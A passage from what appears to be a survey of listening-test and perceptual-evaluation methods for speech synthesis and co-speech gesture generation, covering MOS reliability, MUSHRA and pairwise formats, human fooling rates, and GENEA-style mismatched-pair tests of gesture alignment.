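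Chiang and colleagues collected nine ratings of each clip, or 450 per system, and split the clips among ten questionnaires. With the same invented values, and even with the sentences fixed, two systems 0.1 apart would swap about 29% of the time if the same nine people filled in all ten questionnaires, and about 12% of the time if each questionnaire had a different nine people. Either way, the unstable order of VITS and Tacotron 2 is unsurprising. All twelve tests used the same 50 sentences, so the choice of text cannot explain any of the swaps, but another 50 sentences might have given a different order in all twelve.

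Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to consider challenging text because it can reveal more differences between systems than ordinary sentences do, but they give no figures. If difficult text only widens the existing gaps, it turns ties into wins without changing the order. If one system handles long numbers or rare names better and another handles everyday prose better, the order can change. The right choice of text then depends on what people will use the system for.

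Minixhofer et al. ran a joint test on four kinds of speech. All systems imitated the same speakers, so a listener's preference for a particular voice could not favour one system. The overall MOS averages the four kinds of speech, so a system that is excellent on audiobooks but poor on children's speech can tie with one that is mediocre on both.

### Paragraphs and context

Most listening tests use single sentences, although audiobooks and conversations are longer. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) compared ratings of separate sentences and whole paragraphs, using 103 paragraphs of news read by a person and by a Google synthesiser. Listeners rated the synthesiser's paragraphs lower than its separate sentences, but rated the human paragraphs slightly higher than the human sentences. The person was therefore rated above the synthesiser in both tests, by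 a wider margin for paragraphs.

A paragraph's score was hard to predict from its sentences. The best single predictor, the score of the highest-rated sentence, explained only 12% of the variation. This is probably partly due to noise, since each item had only eight ratings and all the synthetic paragraphs came from one system. Clark and colleagues did not compare rival synthesisers, so their results don't show whether longer text changes the order of systems.

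Listeners also heard a sentence and rated how well the next one followed it. The synthesiser processed each sentence separately, so the second sentence was the same audio in every case. It scored higher after synthetic speech than on its own, and lowest after the human reader. In two-person conversations, synthetic turns scored 3.8 to 4.0 alone and 4.3 to 4.4 after another synthetic voice, while human turns stayed between 4.6 and 4.7. Some of the rise may come from the change in question, because listeners rated naturalness for speech on its own and appropriateness for speech in context.

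Clark and colleagues think that listeners partly judged whether the two sentences matched in quality. If so, a test in which each system supplies its own context could favour a mediocre but consistent system, while human context would expose its flaws. That could change the order of systems with similar scores, but in these experiments only the scores changed, and human speech always ranked first.

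In *Factors Affecting the Evaluation of Synthetic Speech in Context*, O'Mahony, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues (2021) also start from the finding that context can raise scores, and they consider it unclear how to test longer texts. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated the same synthetic speech differently after doing a task with a virtual character than in an ordinary online test. Both findings concern scores rather than the ranking of competing systems.

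Clip length alone may matter less. In a student thesis, Hongell tested three synthetic voices at four clip lengths and found no significant effect of length on MOS, but called the result inconclusive.

### Loudness

Cooper and colleagues report that differences in volume also affect naturalness ratings, and they recommend adjusting all clips to the same level with a standard program. They do not say how large the effect is or whether it has ever reversed a ranking. A volume difference could do so more easily than a change of context, because context usually affects every system in a test, whereas one team's louder audio affects only that team's score. If extra volume added 0.15 points to the score of a system that is truly 0.1 worse than its rival, that system would score 0.05 higher on average, and more listeners would make the wrong result more certain.

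## Do different kinds of listening test rank the same systems alike?

A MOS listener rates one clip at a time and compares it with others only from memory. Pairwise comparisons, MUSHRA tests and best-worst scaling present clips side by side. These formats usually agree about systems that differ clearly and disagree mostly about systems of similar quality. Disagreements are larger when the format also changes the question, for example from how good a voice sounds to whether it belongs to a person.

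### What each format asks of the listener

People who pick the better of two clips don't have to score either one, so they avoid several rating biases. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) lists biases such as range-equalizing bias and contraction bias, which is the reluctance to use the ends of a scale.

The statistics are also simple. If two systems are equally good, each wins about half of the votes, and a binomial test gives the probability of a more lopsided result. For example, a split of 120 to 80 or wider would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% threshold, a test needs roughly

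$$n \approx \frac{2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

independent votes, where $p$ is the better system's true win rate. That is about 200 votes if it wins 60% of the time and 800 if it wins 55%.

The drawback of comparing every pair is that 20 systems form 190 pairs, so collecting 200 votes on each would take 38,000 votes. Kayyar, Dittmar and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Evaluation of Text-to-Speech Models*, studied a quicker format called ranking by elimination, in which listeners repeatedly remove the worst clip from a set until only the best remains. Researchers can also use the votes so far to choose the next pairs. A good sorting procedure can order 20 systems with about 62 comparisons, but each system's place then depends on fewer results, so one wrong result between two close systems can distort the ranking more.

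Counting votes also discards the size of each difference, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A is 0.2 points better than system B on six sentences out of ten and 1.0 point worse on the other four. B's MOS is 0.28 higher, but if listeners notice every difference, A wins 60% of the pairwise votes. Both results are correct, since A is better on more sentences but worse on average. The reversal depends on listeners hearing the small differences. If they chose A only 70% of the time on the six sentences where it is better, and never on the other four, A would win 42% of the votes and B would lead in both tests.

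In a comparison MOS (CMOS) test, as Minixhofer et al. describe it, listeners hear two clips and rate one against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The ratings record the size of the difference, but they also bring back some of the biases of rating scales.

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each screen. When a listener picks the best and worst of four clips, the answer ranks five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered. But the listener has to remember four clips, and a system's score still depends partly on which three others it appears with.

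MUSHRA listeners rate every clip on a screen, so one screen ranks all its clips and shows how far apart they are. But Lechler and Balić note that the standard sets a maximum of 12 clips per screen and an ideal of seven, and they found that five or six worked best for online listeners. A comparison of 20 systems therefore has to be split over several screens or tests.

### Several formats on the same speech

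*Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs* (Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues, 2024) reports new MOS, pairwise and best-worst tests on some of the clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. It examines whether the three formats gave the same pattern of results, how fast listeners worked in each, and which one they preferred.

A comparison using systems from the 2013 Challenge found the formats broadly equally valid. MOS is often chosen for convenience, but it may not be the fastest or easiest format for listeners. Best-worst scaling has theoretical advantages, but listeners seemed to like it less. The systems varied widely in quality, so any reasonable format should rank most of them similarly. Systems closer in quality would be a harder test of whether the formats agree.

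Camp and colleagues tested such systems at Google. In 40 cases from their repeated tests, listeners compared two systems directly and also rated each system in its own MOS test, on the same sentences. The direct comparisons used a seven-point scale like that of CMOS.

| Measure of the gap between two systems | Correlation between original and repeat | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.98 | 0.81 |
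| Difference between two MOS tests | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Direct comparisons were more repeatable than MOS ratings, although the intervals of the two rank correlations overlap. Having few listeners also affected them less. The usual formula understated the error of a direct comparison by a factor of only 1.67, so 1,000 comparison ratings were equivalent to about 360 independent ones, nearly three times as many as for MOS.

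Part of this advantage probably comes from having the same people judge both systems, which the separate MOS tests did not ensure. A MOS test run like Blizzard's should therefore regain some of the lost precision.

The formats did not always find the same significant differences. Camp and colleagues chose their 40 cases to include ten where only the direct comparison had found a significant difference and ten where only the MOS tests had. Because they chose the cases this way, the counts do not show how often this happens. The questions also differed, since MOS listeners rated naturalness and the others said which clip sounded better.

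Lechler and Balić compared standard MUSHRA, their one-codec-at-a-time version (MUSHRA-1S) and an ordinary MOS test on speech codecs, using the same 100 clean recordings and online listeners from Prolific.

MOS and both kinds of MUSHRA ranked three clearly different versions of the Opus codec in the same order. With four codecs that were closer in quality, the formats agreed on five of the six pairs, finding four significant differences and one tie. In the sixth pair, both kinds of MUSHRA found a significant difference, but MOS did not. A shortage of ratings does not explain this, because the MOS test had eight ratings per clip and the MUSHRA tests aimed for at least six.

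The test formats ranked codecs differently only among four high-quality ones, including Stablecodec and ESC. MUSHRA-1S ranked ESC above Stablecodec with the weaker anchor and below it with the stronger one, while standard MUSHRA ranked Stablecodec higher with both. Collecting more ratings in the standard test did not change its result, and the MUSHRA-1S result also held when the test was repeated. The MOS test ranked ESC above Stablecodec, as MUSHRA-1S did with the weaker anchor, but its scores bunched near the top of the scale and could not separate neighbouring codecs, so its order means little.

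### The choice of reference and anchor

MUSHRA suits codec tests because a codec should reproduce the recording it received, and any audible difference from the reference is a fault. Lechler and Balić accordingly treat standard MUSHRA as the ground truth. Speech synthesis has no single correct output, so a difference from the reference is not necessarily a fault.

The ITU (2015) standard describes MUSHRA as a method for audio of intermediate quality, but the best synthetic speech is now better than that. Because the scale stops at 100, a listener who gives the human recording 100 and then hears a synthetic voice that sounds better can give both 100, which hides the difference, or mark the synthetic voice down for being different. Researchers who drop listeners for rating the hidden copy of the reference too low, as the 2023 Blizzard organisers did, may also remove people who prefer the synthetic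 voice.

Varadhan and colleagues call the tendency to reward similarity to the reference "reference-matching bias". They also criticise MUSHRA for being unclear about what to judge, because listeners without detailed guidance decide for themselves how much to mark down noise, flat delivery or a mispronounced word. Several of them had already studied both problems with three synthesisers in Hindi and Tamil, and had proposed two variants of MUSHRA. That work grew to 246,000 ratings. One variant does not tell listeners that there is a reference, so that a synthetic voice can score above it. The other gives them detailed guidelines, which made raters agree more closely.

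The usual low anchor, the reference with everything above 3.5 kHz removed, sounds muffled but keeps a real person's timing and intonation. This makes it a poor lower limit for a synthesiser whose audio is clean but whose delivery is flat. Using an anchor closer in quality to the systems being tested also changes which differences a test can detect. In Lechler and Balić's high-quality test, raising the anchor from Opus at 6 kilobits per second to Opus at 9 lowered the codecs' scores and widened the gaps among the weaker three. It did not help to separate the best two, probably because the reference had a wider frequency range than any codec and sounded much better than both.

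Some researchers have stopped using these formats. *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a system that extracts chosen sounds from a recording, avoids reference-based tests because many real mixtures have no trustworthy reference and a very good reference might lower the scores of good outputs. It also rejects purely pairwise tests, because a win does not show whether the winner is good enough to use. In its hybrid test, people hear outputs side by side and rate each on an absolute scale.

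### Counting how often listeners take a voice for a person

Varadhan and colleagues propose measuring a system against human speech directly. Their human fooling rate (HFR) is the share of clips from a system that listeners believe a person spoke. Listeners hear one clip at a time and choose between "human" and "machine". With $N$ listeners and $T$ trials each,

$$\text{HFR} = \frac{100}{N \times T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}(y_{i,j}=\text{human}),$$

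where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if listener $i$ answers "human" on trial $j$ and 0 otherwise. The instructions tell listeners to watch for signs such as a robotic voice, odd pauses or skipped words.

The listeners were 135 native speakers of American English. One experiment used Expresso, a dataset of expressive speech by voice actors, and tested seven systems and the actors' own recordings in both formats.

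| Voice | HFR | MUSHRA |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT (commercial) | 71.5% | 85.4 |
| Human recordings | 70.7% | 74.8 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 69.9% | 80.4 |
| F5-TTS | 50.3% | 70.8 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 44.6% | 68.2 |
| XTTS | 41.8% | 76.6 |
| StyleTTS2 | 38.6% | 71.2 |
| VoiceCraft | 30.5% | 49.0 |

MUSHRA and HFR give the same best two synthesisers and the same worst one, but they rank four of the 21 pairs of systems in opposite orders. XTTS and StyleTTS2 both beat F5-TTS and GPT-SoVITS on MUSHRA but lose to them on HFR. F5-TTS leads XTTS by 8.5 points on HFR, which exceeds the margin of error of about 6. XTTS leads F5-TTS by 5.8 points on MUSHRA, which is large for a test with at least 30 listeners, but Varadhan and colleagues publish no margins of error for those scores, so a real reversal is likely but not proven.

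They attribute high MUSHRA scores among easily detected systems partly to reference-matching bias. That explanation fits this table badly. If listeners had mainly rewarded similarity to a human reference, the human recordings should have come first, yet three systems scored above them. A simpler explanation is that the tests asked different questions. A listener can enjoy a clear, pleasant voice and still notice that it is synthetic. When 15 people marked what revealed a voice as synthetic, they most often chose a digital voice quality for the open systems (36% of clips), followed by unnatural pauses (23%) and flat delivery (21%).

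Whether a system seems to match human speech also depends on the test format. The StyleTTS2 paper had reported that listeners preferred the system to the human reader of LJSpeech by 0.28 on the CMOS scale. In the fooling test on LJSpeech, people took StyleTTS2 for a human 61% of the time and the actual reader for a human 78% of the time.

Listeners judged real human speech to be human only 71% to 78% of the time, depending on the recordings, so a fooling rate should be reported with the human score from the same test. Varadhan and colleagues recommend testing on recordings that people readily recognise as human, because a system can easily match a monotonous reader. The method is also fairly quick, at an average of 24 seconds per judgement compared with 42 for MUSHRA, though a yes or no carries less information than a position on a 100-point scale.

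### Does a fooling rate depend on the other systems?

The question "human or machine?" mentions no other system, but listeners still have to decide how human a clip must sound before they answer "human". A simple model from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise, makes the problem clear. If clips from a system vary around an average human-likeness $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and listeners answer "human" above a threshold $c$, then

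$$\text{HFR} = 100 \times \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - c}{\sigma}\right).$$

Other systems in the session can move the threshold $c$. Very poor voices might make a mediocre one seem human by contrast, and a session full of synthetic speech might make listeners suspicious of all the voices. Suppose a system's average is one standard deviation below that of real speech. The system passes 37% of the time if the threshold lets real speech pass 75% of the time, and 61% of the time if it lets real speech pass 90% of the time.

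A moving threshold changes all the rates but not the order, as long as $\sigma$ is the same for every system. Comparison with the human rate also removes it, because

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{human rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{system's rate})$$

does not contain $c$. In the example, $d'$ is 1 under both thresholds. Varadhan and colleagues did not vary the mix of systems, so the size of the real effect is unknown. A fooling rate probably depends less on the competition than a MOS does, since real speech gives listeners a fixed idea of what they are looking for, but it is not free of it.

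The choice of recordings matters more in their data. StyleTTS2 fooled listeners 11.7 points more often than F5-TTS on LJSpeech, which StyleTTS2 had seen in training, but F5-TTS led by the same 11.7 points on Expresso. Both gaps exceed their margins of error, so the ranking strictly reversed even though the question and the kind of listener stayed the same.

### Hearing the real recording at the same time

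Researchers also use "fooling rate" for a test in which listeners hear a real recording and its synthetic copy together and pick the real one. A perfect copy would fool listeners 50% of the time in this test but would match the human rate of 70% or more in the one-clip test, so the two rates are not comparable.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) used the paired design to test Qwen3-TTS, a recent open system that can copy a voice from either a recording with its transcript or a numerical summary of the voice. Three annotators judged 100 pairs per system, built from recordings of real meetings. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts audio, judged the same pairs.

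| System | Fooled the annotators | Fooled Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, from the voice summary | 35.6% | 11% |
| Qwen3-TTS, from recording and transcript | 27.0% | 12% |
| Chatterbox | 9.0% | 11% |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0% | 3% |
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 5% |

F5-TTS fooled people about half the time in Varadhan and colleagues' tests and 1% of the time here. The change of format explains only part of that drop. On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, F5-TTS's fooling rate was 47% and the human rate was 71%, which gives a $d'$ of 0.62. The same model predicts a paired fooling rate of $\Phi(-d'/\sqrt{2})$, or about 33%.

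Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the recordings. All three annotators said they listened for background speakers and channel noise, which the clones lacked, so they could often identify the real clip without judging the voice. A system that also reproduced the recording conditions would have done better, even if its voice sounded no more natural.

Three annotators are too few to settle close results, as Baroudi and colleagues acknowledge about the gap between the two Qwen3-TTS versions. In the annotators' judgments, both versions led the other systems by much more than sampling noise, but Gemini barely separated them from Chatterbox. On LibriSpeech, where only Gemini judged, XTTS-v2 fooled it most often, at 26%. An automatic listener can therefore rank systems differently from human listeners even when both hear the same clips and answer the same question.

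## Why can a gesture system score well on matching speech that it ignores?

People who judge whether gestures fit the speech also respond to how realistic the movement looks. A system that produces realistic movement can therefore score well on speech–gesture alignment even if that movement is unrelated to the speech.

### Real movement with the wrong speech

The 2020 GENEA Challenge ran into this problem when it included the actor's own movements twice, once with the speech that went with them and once with speech from another moment. The second version stood in for a system that moves like a person but ignores the speech, so the organisers expected it to score lowest on matching the speech.

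One group of 125 raters watched silent clips and rated their realism from 0 to 100. Another 125 heard the speech and rated how appropriate the gestures were for it. Kucherenko and colleagues told this second group to ignore the quality of the movement.

| Source of the movement | Median realism | Median alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, right speech | 72 | 81 |
| Actor, wrong speech | 72 (same clips) | 56 |
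| Entry SC | 57 | 50 |
| Entry SD | 60 | 49 |
| Entry SE | 49 | 47 |
| Entry SB | 52 | 43 |
| Audio-only baseline | 46 | 40 |
| Text-only baseline | 55 | 38 |
| Entry SA | 38 | 35 |

Raters noticed the wrong speech and scored the actor 25 points lower for it. But his movements still scored higher than those of all seven systems, even though the systems had generated theirs for the sentences the raters heard. His lead over SC, the best system, is small. The 99% intervals of the two medians do not overlap, but those of the means do, so the safest reading is that real movement with the wrong speech did at least as well as the best system.

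A simple model gives a rough idea of how much realism counted. Suppose that a clip's alignment rating is

$$A = a + bR + cS,$$

where $R$ is its realism, $S$ is how well the movement really fits the speech, and $c$ is positive. Raters who followed the instructions perfectly would have a $b$ of 0. The actor's mismatched clips have an $S$ of about 0, a mean realism of 67.6 and a mean alignment rating of 53.3. SC has means of 55.8 and 50.6. Subtracting one from the other gives $2.7 = 11.8b - cS_{SC}$. If SC's movement fits the speech at least as well as random movement would, $b$ is at least 0.23, so ten extra points of realism added two or more points to the alignment rating. The estimate would be lower if an actor's gestures tend to suit his other sentences too.

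Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) later returned to these ratings from the 2022 Challenge in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* and found a correlation of 0.51 between a clip's average realism and average alignment ratings. That correlation alone would not prove that raters were biased, since a good system may be good at both. The mismatched clips are stronger evidence of bias because their movement was realistic but unrelated to the speech.

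A gesture system trained on speech can learn a lot about movement and little about speech, because each pose closely resembles the one before, while the link between speech and gesture is loose. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGesture*, describe gesture generators that mostly continue their own past movement and neglect the audio. To prevent this in their own system, which drives a humanoid robot, they hid the past movement 15% of the time during training, so that the generator had to rely on the audio.

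### Silent clips and mismatched pairs

Researchers measure realism separately from alignment by removing the sound. The 2020 Challenge did this, and so did its successors. Without sound, neither the speech nor its fit with the movement can affect how viewers judge the movement.

Alignment is harder to isolate because raters can't judge it without seeing the movement. The organisers of the 2022 Challenge used mismatching to solve most of this problem. In this method, raters compare a correct pairing of speech and movement with a wrong pairing from the same system. Researchers had used mismatching before, but only on facial motion or a single gesture system.

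1. The organisers chose 48 stretches of speech and took each system's movement for all of them.
2. They shuffled each system's movement clips so that none stayed with its own speech, and trimmed or extended them to the new length. Every clip still began at the start of a phrase.
3. Raters watched two videos with the same speech. One showed the movement that the system had generated for that speech, and the other showed movement that the same system had generated for different speech.
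4. Raters chose the video whose movement matched the speech better in rhythm, intonation and meaning, or said that the two were equal.

If raters choose the correct pairing $M$ times, the wrong pairing $X$ times and neither $T$ times, the system's score is

$$\frac{M + T/2}{M + X + T}.$$

Motion capture got 590 votes for the correct pairing, 163 for the wrong one and 138 ties, which gives a score of 74.0% when each tie counts as half a vote. A system that ignores the speech scores about 50%, however realistic its motion looks, because neither of its two clips is related to the speech the raters hear. The mismatched condition that did so well in 2020 would also score 50%.

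The score also depends much less on which other systems are in the test, because raters compare each system only with itself. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that researchers could therefore compare scores from separate studies that use the same data, without rebuilding old baselines.

Mismatching detected fewer differences than direct ratings did. In 2020, direct ratings separated 29 of 36 pairs in the alignment test. In 2022, mismatching separated 13 of 45 pairs in the test of full-body systems and 10 of 55 in a parallel test of upper-body systems. Of these 23 differences, 19 were between motion capture and a system. A drop was expected, since some of the 2020 differences were probably differences in realism. Raters also had only three possible answers, and the systems may have been close together.

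The method is still flawed because a system's movement clips vary in realism, and some raters will choose the mismatched clip if it looks better. In the 2022 data, the correlation between a clip's average realism and how often raters chose it was 0.26 for full-body movement and 0.32 for upper-body movement. The 2020 figure was 0.51, but the two years' figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Every clip appeared once with the right speech and once with the wrong speech, so the bias towards more realistic clips should not consistently favour either pairing. But it adds noise, which moves scores closer to 50%. For example, raters might choose the correct pairing 65% of the time when both clips are equally realistic. If differences in realism vary as much as the raters' random error, a normal model of their choices gives a score of about 61%. A system whose clips vary widely in realism would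 therefore get a lower alignment score than an equally well-aligned system whose clips are similar in realism.

### How the rankings diverged in 2022 and 2023

Ten teams took part in the 2022 Challenge and twelve in the 2023 Challenge. Both Challenges used recordings of two-person conversations, and in both, the systems ranked differently on realism than on alignment. The table shows motion capture and some of the systems, including a baseline (BM) adapted from a 2022 entry. The 2022 figures are from the full-body test.

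| Year | Source of the movement | Median realism | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Motion capture | 70 | 74.0% |
| 2022 | FSA | 71 | 57.1% |
| 2022 | FSC | 53 | 53.0% |
| 2022 | FSH | 36 | 60.5% |
| 2023 | Motion capture | 71 | 73.6% |
| 2023 | SG | 69 | 61.8% |
| 2023 | SF | 65 | 55.8% |
| 2023 | SJ | 51 | 58.4% |
| 2023 | SL | 51 | 51.7% |
| 2023 | BM | 43 | 56.6% |

FSA was significantly more realistic than motion capture in 2022, but much less aligned with the speech. It could beat motion capture on realism because its developers joined pieces of recorded movement that they had chosen by hand for quality, whereas some of the motion-capture recordings had faults, especially in the fingers. Using better recordings did not help FSA much with choosing the right movement for the sentence.

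FSC and FSH ranked in opposite orders on realism and alignment. FSC led by 17 points on realism, with intervals far apart, and FSH was significantly better on alignment. FSH's first place on alignment is less certain, because its lead over FSA was not significant.

Counting ties differently can also change the ranking. In the upper-body test, the least realistic system, USL, barely moved, and raters called its two videos equal in 548 of 989 answers. With ties split evenly, USL scored 56.2% and came third. Without ties, it would score 64% and rank above the leader, USQ, at 62%. That two-point difference is within the margin of error, but counting ties moves the score of a system that moves little closer to chance.

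*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) gave raters five possible answers, so they could say whether one video was slightly or clearly better. It also recruited 600 raters for the alignment test and collected about 1,800 answers for each source of movement. This time 56 of 105 pairs differed significantly, although a more lenient correction for multiple comparisons accounts for some of the improvement.

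SG was the best system on both realism and alignment in 2023. SL tied for third on realism, but its alignment score was not significantly above chance. The baseline BM was less realistic than SL but better aligned, and both differences exceeded the margin of error.

A third test in 2023 produced another reversal. It measured whether a character's movement suited the other person in the conversation while that person was speaking. Raters compared movement that a system had generated for the partner on the screen with movement generated for a different partner, with the character's own speech unchanged. SG had beaten SL by ten points on matching the character's own speech, but here SG scored 46.7%, slightly but significantly below chance, and SL scored 53.4%, slightly above. The below-chance score is hard to explain, but Kucherenko and colleagues mention the artificial conversations they had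 to create for the test as one possible influence.

Realism and alignment were still related. Among the artificial systems, the rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, was 0.71 in 2020, 0.48 and 0.20 in the two tests of 2022, and 0.52 in 2023. These figures are imprecise because each test had only seven to 14 systems, but they suggest that mismatching weakened the link without removing it. Some of the remaining link is probably genuine, since teams with more skill or time may do better on both.

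### One movement with two soundtracks

To remove the remaining effect of realism, Nagy and colleagues varied the speech instead of the movement. Raters see the same movement twice, once with the speech it was generated for and once with other speech, and choose the video where the movement fits the speech better. Any fault in the movement appears in both videos, so it cannot favour either one.

The change could introduce a new bias, because raters might prefer one sentence or voice to another. The two soundtracks in a pair therefore have the same speaker, and each stretch of speech appears equally often as the matching soundtrack and as the mismatched one.

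Raters again chose from five answers. A clear preference counted as two votes, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a vote for each video. The score is the share of votes for the correct pairing, so chance is still 50%.

### Six published systems in one test

Nagy and colleagues used this method in the joint test of six published systems. The test used 108 clips of complete sentences, each 7 to 12 seconds long, from the BEAT2 dataset. Each team submitted five different outputs for every recording, so it could not submit only its best one. More than 600 native English speakers cast over 16,000 votes, with separate groups judging realism and alignment.

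To judge realism, raters watched two silent clips from different sources and chose the one in which the character gestured more like a real person. Nagy and colleagues turned these votes into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two systems' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The table gives the slightly revised ratings they published after collecting another 4,000 votes. The win rates are calculated from the ratings.

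| Source of the movement | Realism (Elo) | Expected wins against motion capture | Alignment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 1118 | – | 73.9% (71–76) |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 45% | 49.5% (47–52) |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 43% | 49.1% (46–52) |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 42% | 60.0% (57–63) |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 | 41% | 57.3% (55–60) |
| AMUSE | 818 | 15% | 51.8% (49–55) |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 8% | 60.9% (58–64) |

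The two systems with the highest realism scores, ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture, scored at chance on alignment. Raters found that their movement fit an unrelated sentence as well as the right one. DiffuseStyleGesture was last on realism by a wide margin but level with HoloGest at the top on alignment.

The ranking of ConvoFusion and DiffuseStyleGesture is therefore strictly reversed between realism and alignment, and the reversal is large. Based on their Elo ratings, ConvoFusion would win about 91% of realism comparisons against DiffuseStyleGesture. On alignment, DiffuseStyleGesture leads by 11 points, and the intervals are well apart. DiffuseStyleGesture would rank last if a researcher asked only about realism and first if they asked only about alignment.

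### What the developers had reported

Nagy and colleagues collected the results of alignment tests that the systems' developers had already run. In those tests, people directly compared or rated different systems' movement.

| System | Developers' alignment result | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuseStyleGesture | About 4.1 out of 5, against 4.2 for real movement | 60.9% |
| HoloGest | 4.47 out of 5, against 4.61 | 60.0% |
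| Semantic Gesticulator | 0.41 for semantic accuracy, against 0.37 | 57.3% |
| AMUSE | Won 35% of comparisons with real movement and lost 52% | 51.8% |
| ConvoFusion | 2.97 out of 5, against 3.53 | 49.5% |
| RAG-Gesture | Preferred to real movement 44.6% of the time | 49.1% |

In the joint test, real movement scored about 24 points above chance at matching the speech, and the best of the six systems scored 11 points above chance. Most of the original results, though, suggest that the systems were close to people.

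RAG-Gesture's score for matching speech looks very much like a realism score. In its developers' own study, raters judging how well gestures fitted the speech preferred its gestures to real ones 44.6% of the time. In the joint test, where the clips were silent, its expected win rate on realism was 43%. Raters in the developers' study may have mostly responded to how natural the movement looked, which would explain the similar figures, but the match could also be a coincidence.

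HoloGest's lead over DiffuseStyleGesture on alignment may have the same cause. In its developers' evaluation, HoloGest scored 4.47 and DiffuseStyleGesture 3.91. When raters compared each system's gestures only with other gestures from the same system, the two were level on alignment, though HoloGest was still far ahead on realism. Nagy and colleagues suggest that HoloGest's greater realism produced its earlier lead.

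### Objections to the result

A system that scores at chance may still produce gestures that look fine to someone watching a single video. Small, regular hand movements, for example, may fit almost any sentence. A character that makes them would then score about 50%, because the wrong speech suits them as well as the right speech. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that mismatching, which measures how specific a movement is to its speech, cannot give a high score to gestures that suit any speech.

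This objection is strongest for rhythm. Natural movement has several rhythms at once, so people can see the same gesture as in time with many different sentences. A gesture with a definite meaning, such as showing the size of an object, fits far fewer. Mismatching may therefore be more sensitive to meaningful gestures than to rhythmic ones. However, when raters explained their choices, they named rhythm and timing more often than meaning, emphasis or emotion, for every system and for motion capture.

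RAG-Gesture's score is surprising because its developers added the gesture database to make its movements more meaningful. The test gave it enough chances to produce meaningful gestures, since about 59% of the clips contained at least one in the original recording. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the retrieved gestures may not have fitted the speech closely enough, or that the system may have blurred them when blending them into the rest of the movement.

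Retraining and the changes that came with it may also have lowered some systems' scores on either measure. Besides the changes to Semantic Gesticulator, HoloGest and DiffuseStyleGesture, ConvoFusion's developers had to rebuild the parts that encode movement and replace the way it represents speech. AMUSE could generate only ten seconds at a time, so its developers joined two pieces for longer clips, and kept the lower body still.

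They cannot explain RAG-Gesture's score, however, because its developers originally trained it on BEAT2 and submitted that model unchanged, and it still scored at chance. Retraining also would not easily explain why ConvoFusion lost all measurable alignment while keeping the best realism of the six. The dataset may still matter, and Nagy and colleagues limit their conclusions to BEAT2.

Motion capture scored consistently in these tests, with 74.0% and 75.4% in the two tests of 2022, 73.6% in 2023 and about 74% in the joint test. The tests used different recordings and two versions of mismatching, and their scoring rules differed slightly, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, it suggests that raters can reliably tell when real gestures belong to the speech, but that they fairly often choose wrongly or see no difference.

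### A system that matched motion capture on both measures

The gap between people and machines has since closed on this test. After submitting their paper, Nagy and colleagues added a seventh system, Seamless, from the developers of Seamless Interaction, a large dataset of recorded conversations. Seamless has 250 million parameters and had not been trained on BEAT2.

Nagy and colleagues give Seamless an Elo rating of 1112 for realism, against 1118 for motion capture, so it would win about 49% of comparisons between the two. Its alignment score was 75.1%, with an interval of 71% to 79%, against 73.9% for motion capture. Seamless could therefore be a few points better or worse than the recordings, but it scored far above every other system in the test.

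This result weakens one possible criticism of mismatching, that artificial systems score badly because the method favours real recordings. Seamless also came first among the systems on both realism and alignment, so a system does not have to give up realism for alignment, although the reversal between ConvoFusion and DiffuseStyleGesture might suggest that it does.

Nagy and colleagues call the result a breakthrough but caution that it does not make the movement perfect. The BEAT2 recordings contain capture faults, and some of the actors gesture less expressively than others. Seamless was also trained on different data from the other six systems, so its lead does not show that its design is better.

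### Mismatching in papers from 2026

Few researchers outside the GENEA group seem to have adopted mismatching. Nagy and colleagues surveyed 26 papers from 2023 to 2025, and none used it to test alignment or controlled for realism in any other way.

Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four systems and motion capture on BEAT2 in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, with separate ratings for motion quality and match to speech. Forty-nine people rated silent clips for human-likeness, variety and freedom from animation errors. Another 52 heard the speech and rated how well the gestures fitted its timing and its content. They describe GENEA's mismatched pairs in their survey of earlier work, but they used direct ratings from 1 to 7 instead.

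In their results, clips that looked more human also tended to score higher on matching speech, which is the pattern mismatching is meant to prevent. Across 60 generated clips, human-likeness had a rank correlation of 0.65 with speech timing and 0.62 with content match, although different people rated human-likeness and speech match. Timing and content ratings had a correlation of 0.97, so raters barely distinguished between them. SemConFlow, which some of the same researchers had developed, came first on all five questions. It may match speech best, but looking the most human may also have raised its scores on the two speech questions.

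Realism determined only part of the order. SemTalk generally came second in the silent test, but EMAGE came second on both speech questions. If raters in the second group had judged only realism, the two systems should have kept their places, apart from chance differences.

Researchers have also started to build systems that generate speech and movement together, so one system may have a better sentence or a livelier voice to move to than another. In *Motion-Omni*, Ma, Tao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the competing movement systems the same generated audio. This prevents the words and voice from favouring one system, but it does not by itself control for realism. Two systems' movements still differ in quality when they accompany the same sentence, as they did in the 2020 Challenge.

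## Does the appearance of the animated character change the verdict on its gestures?

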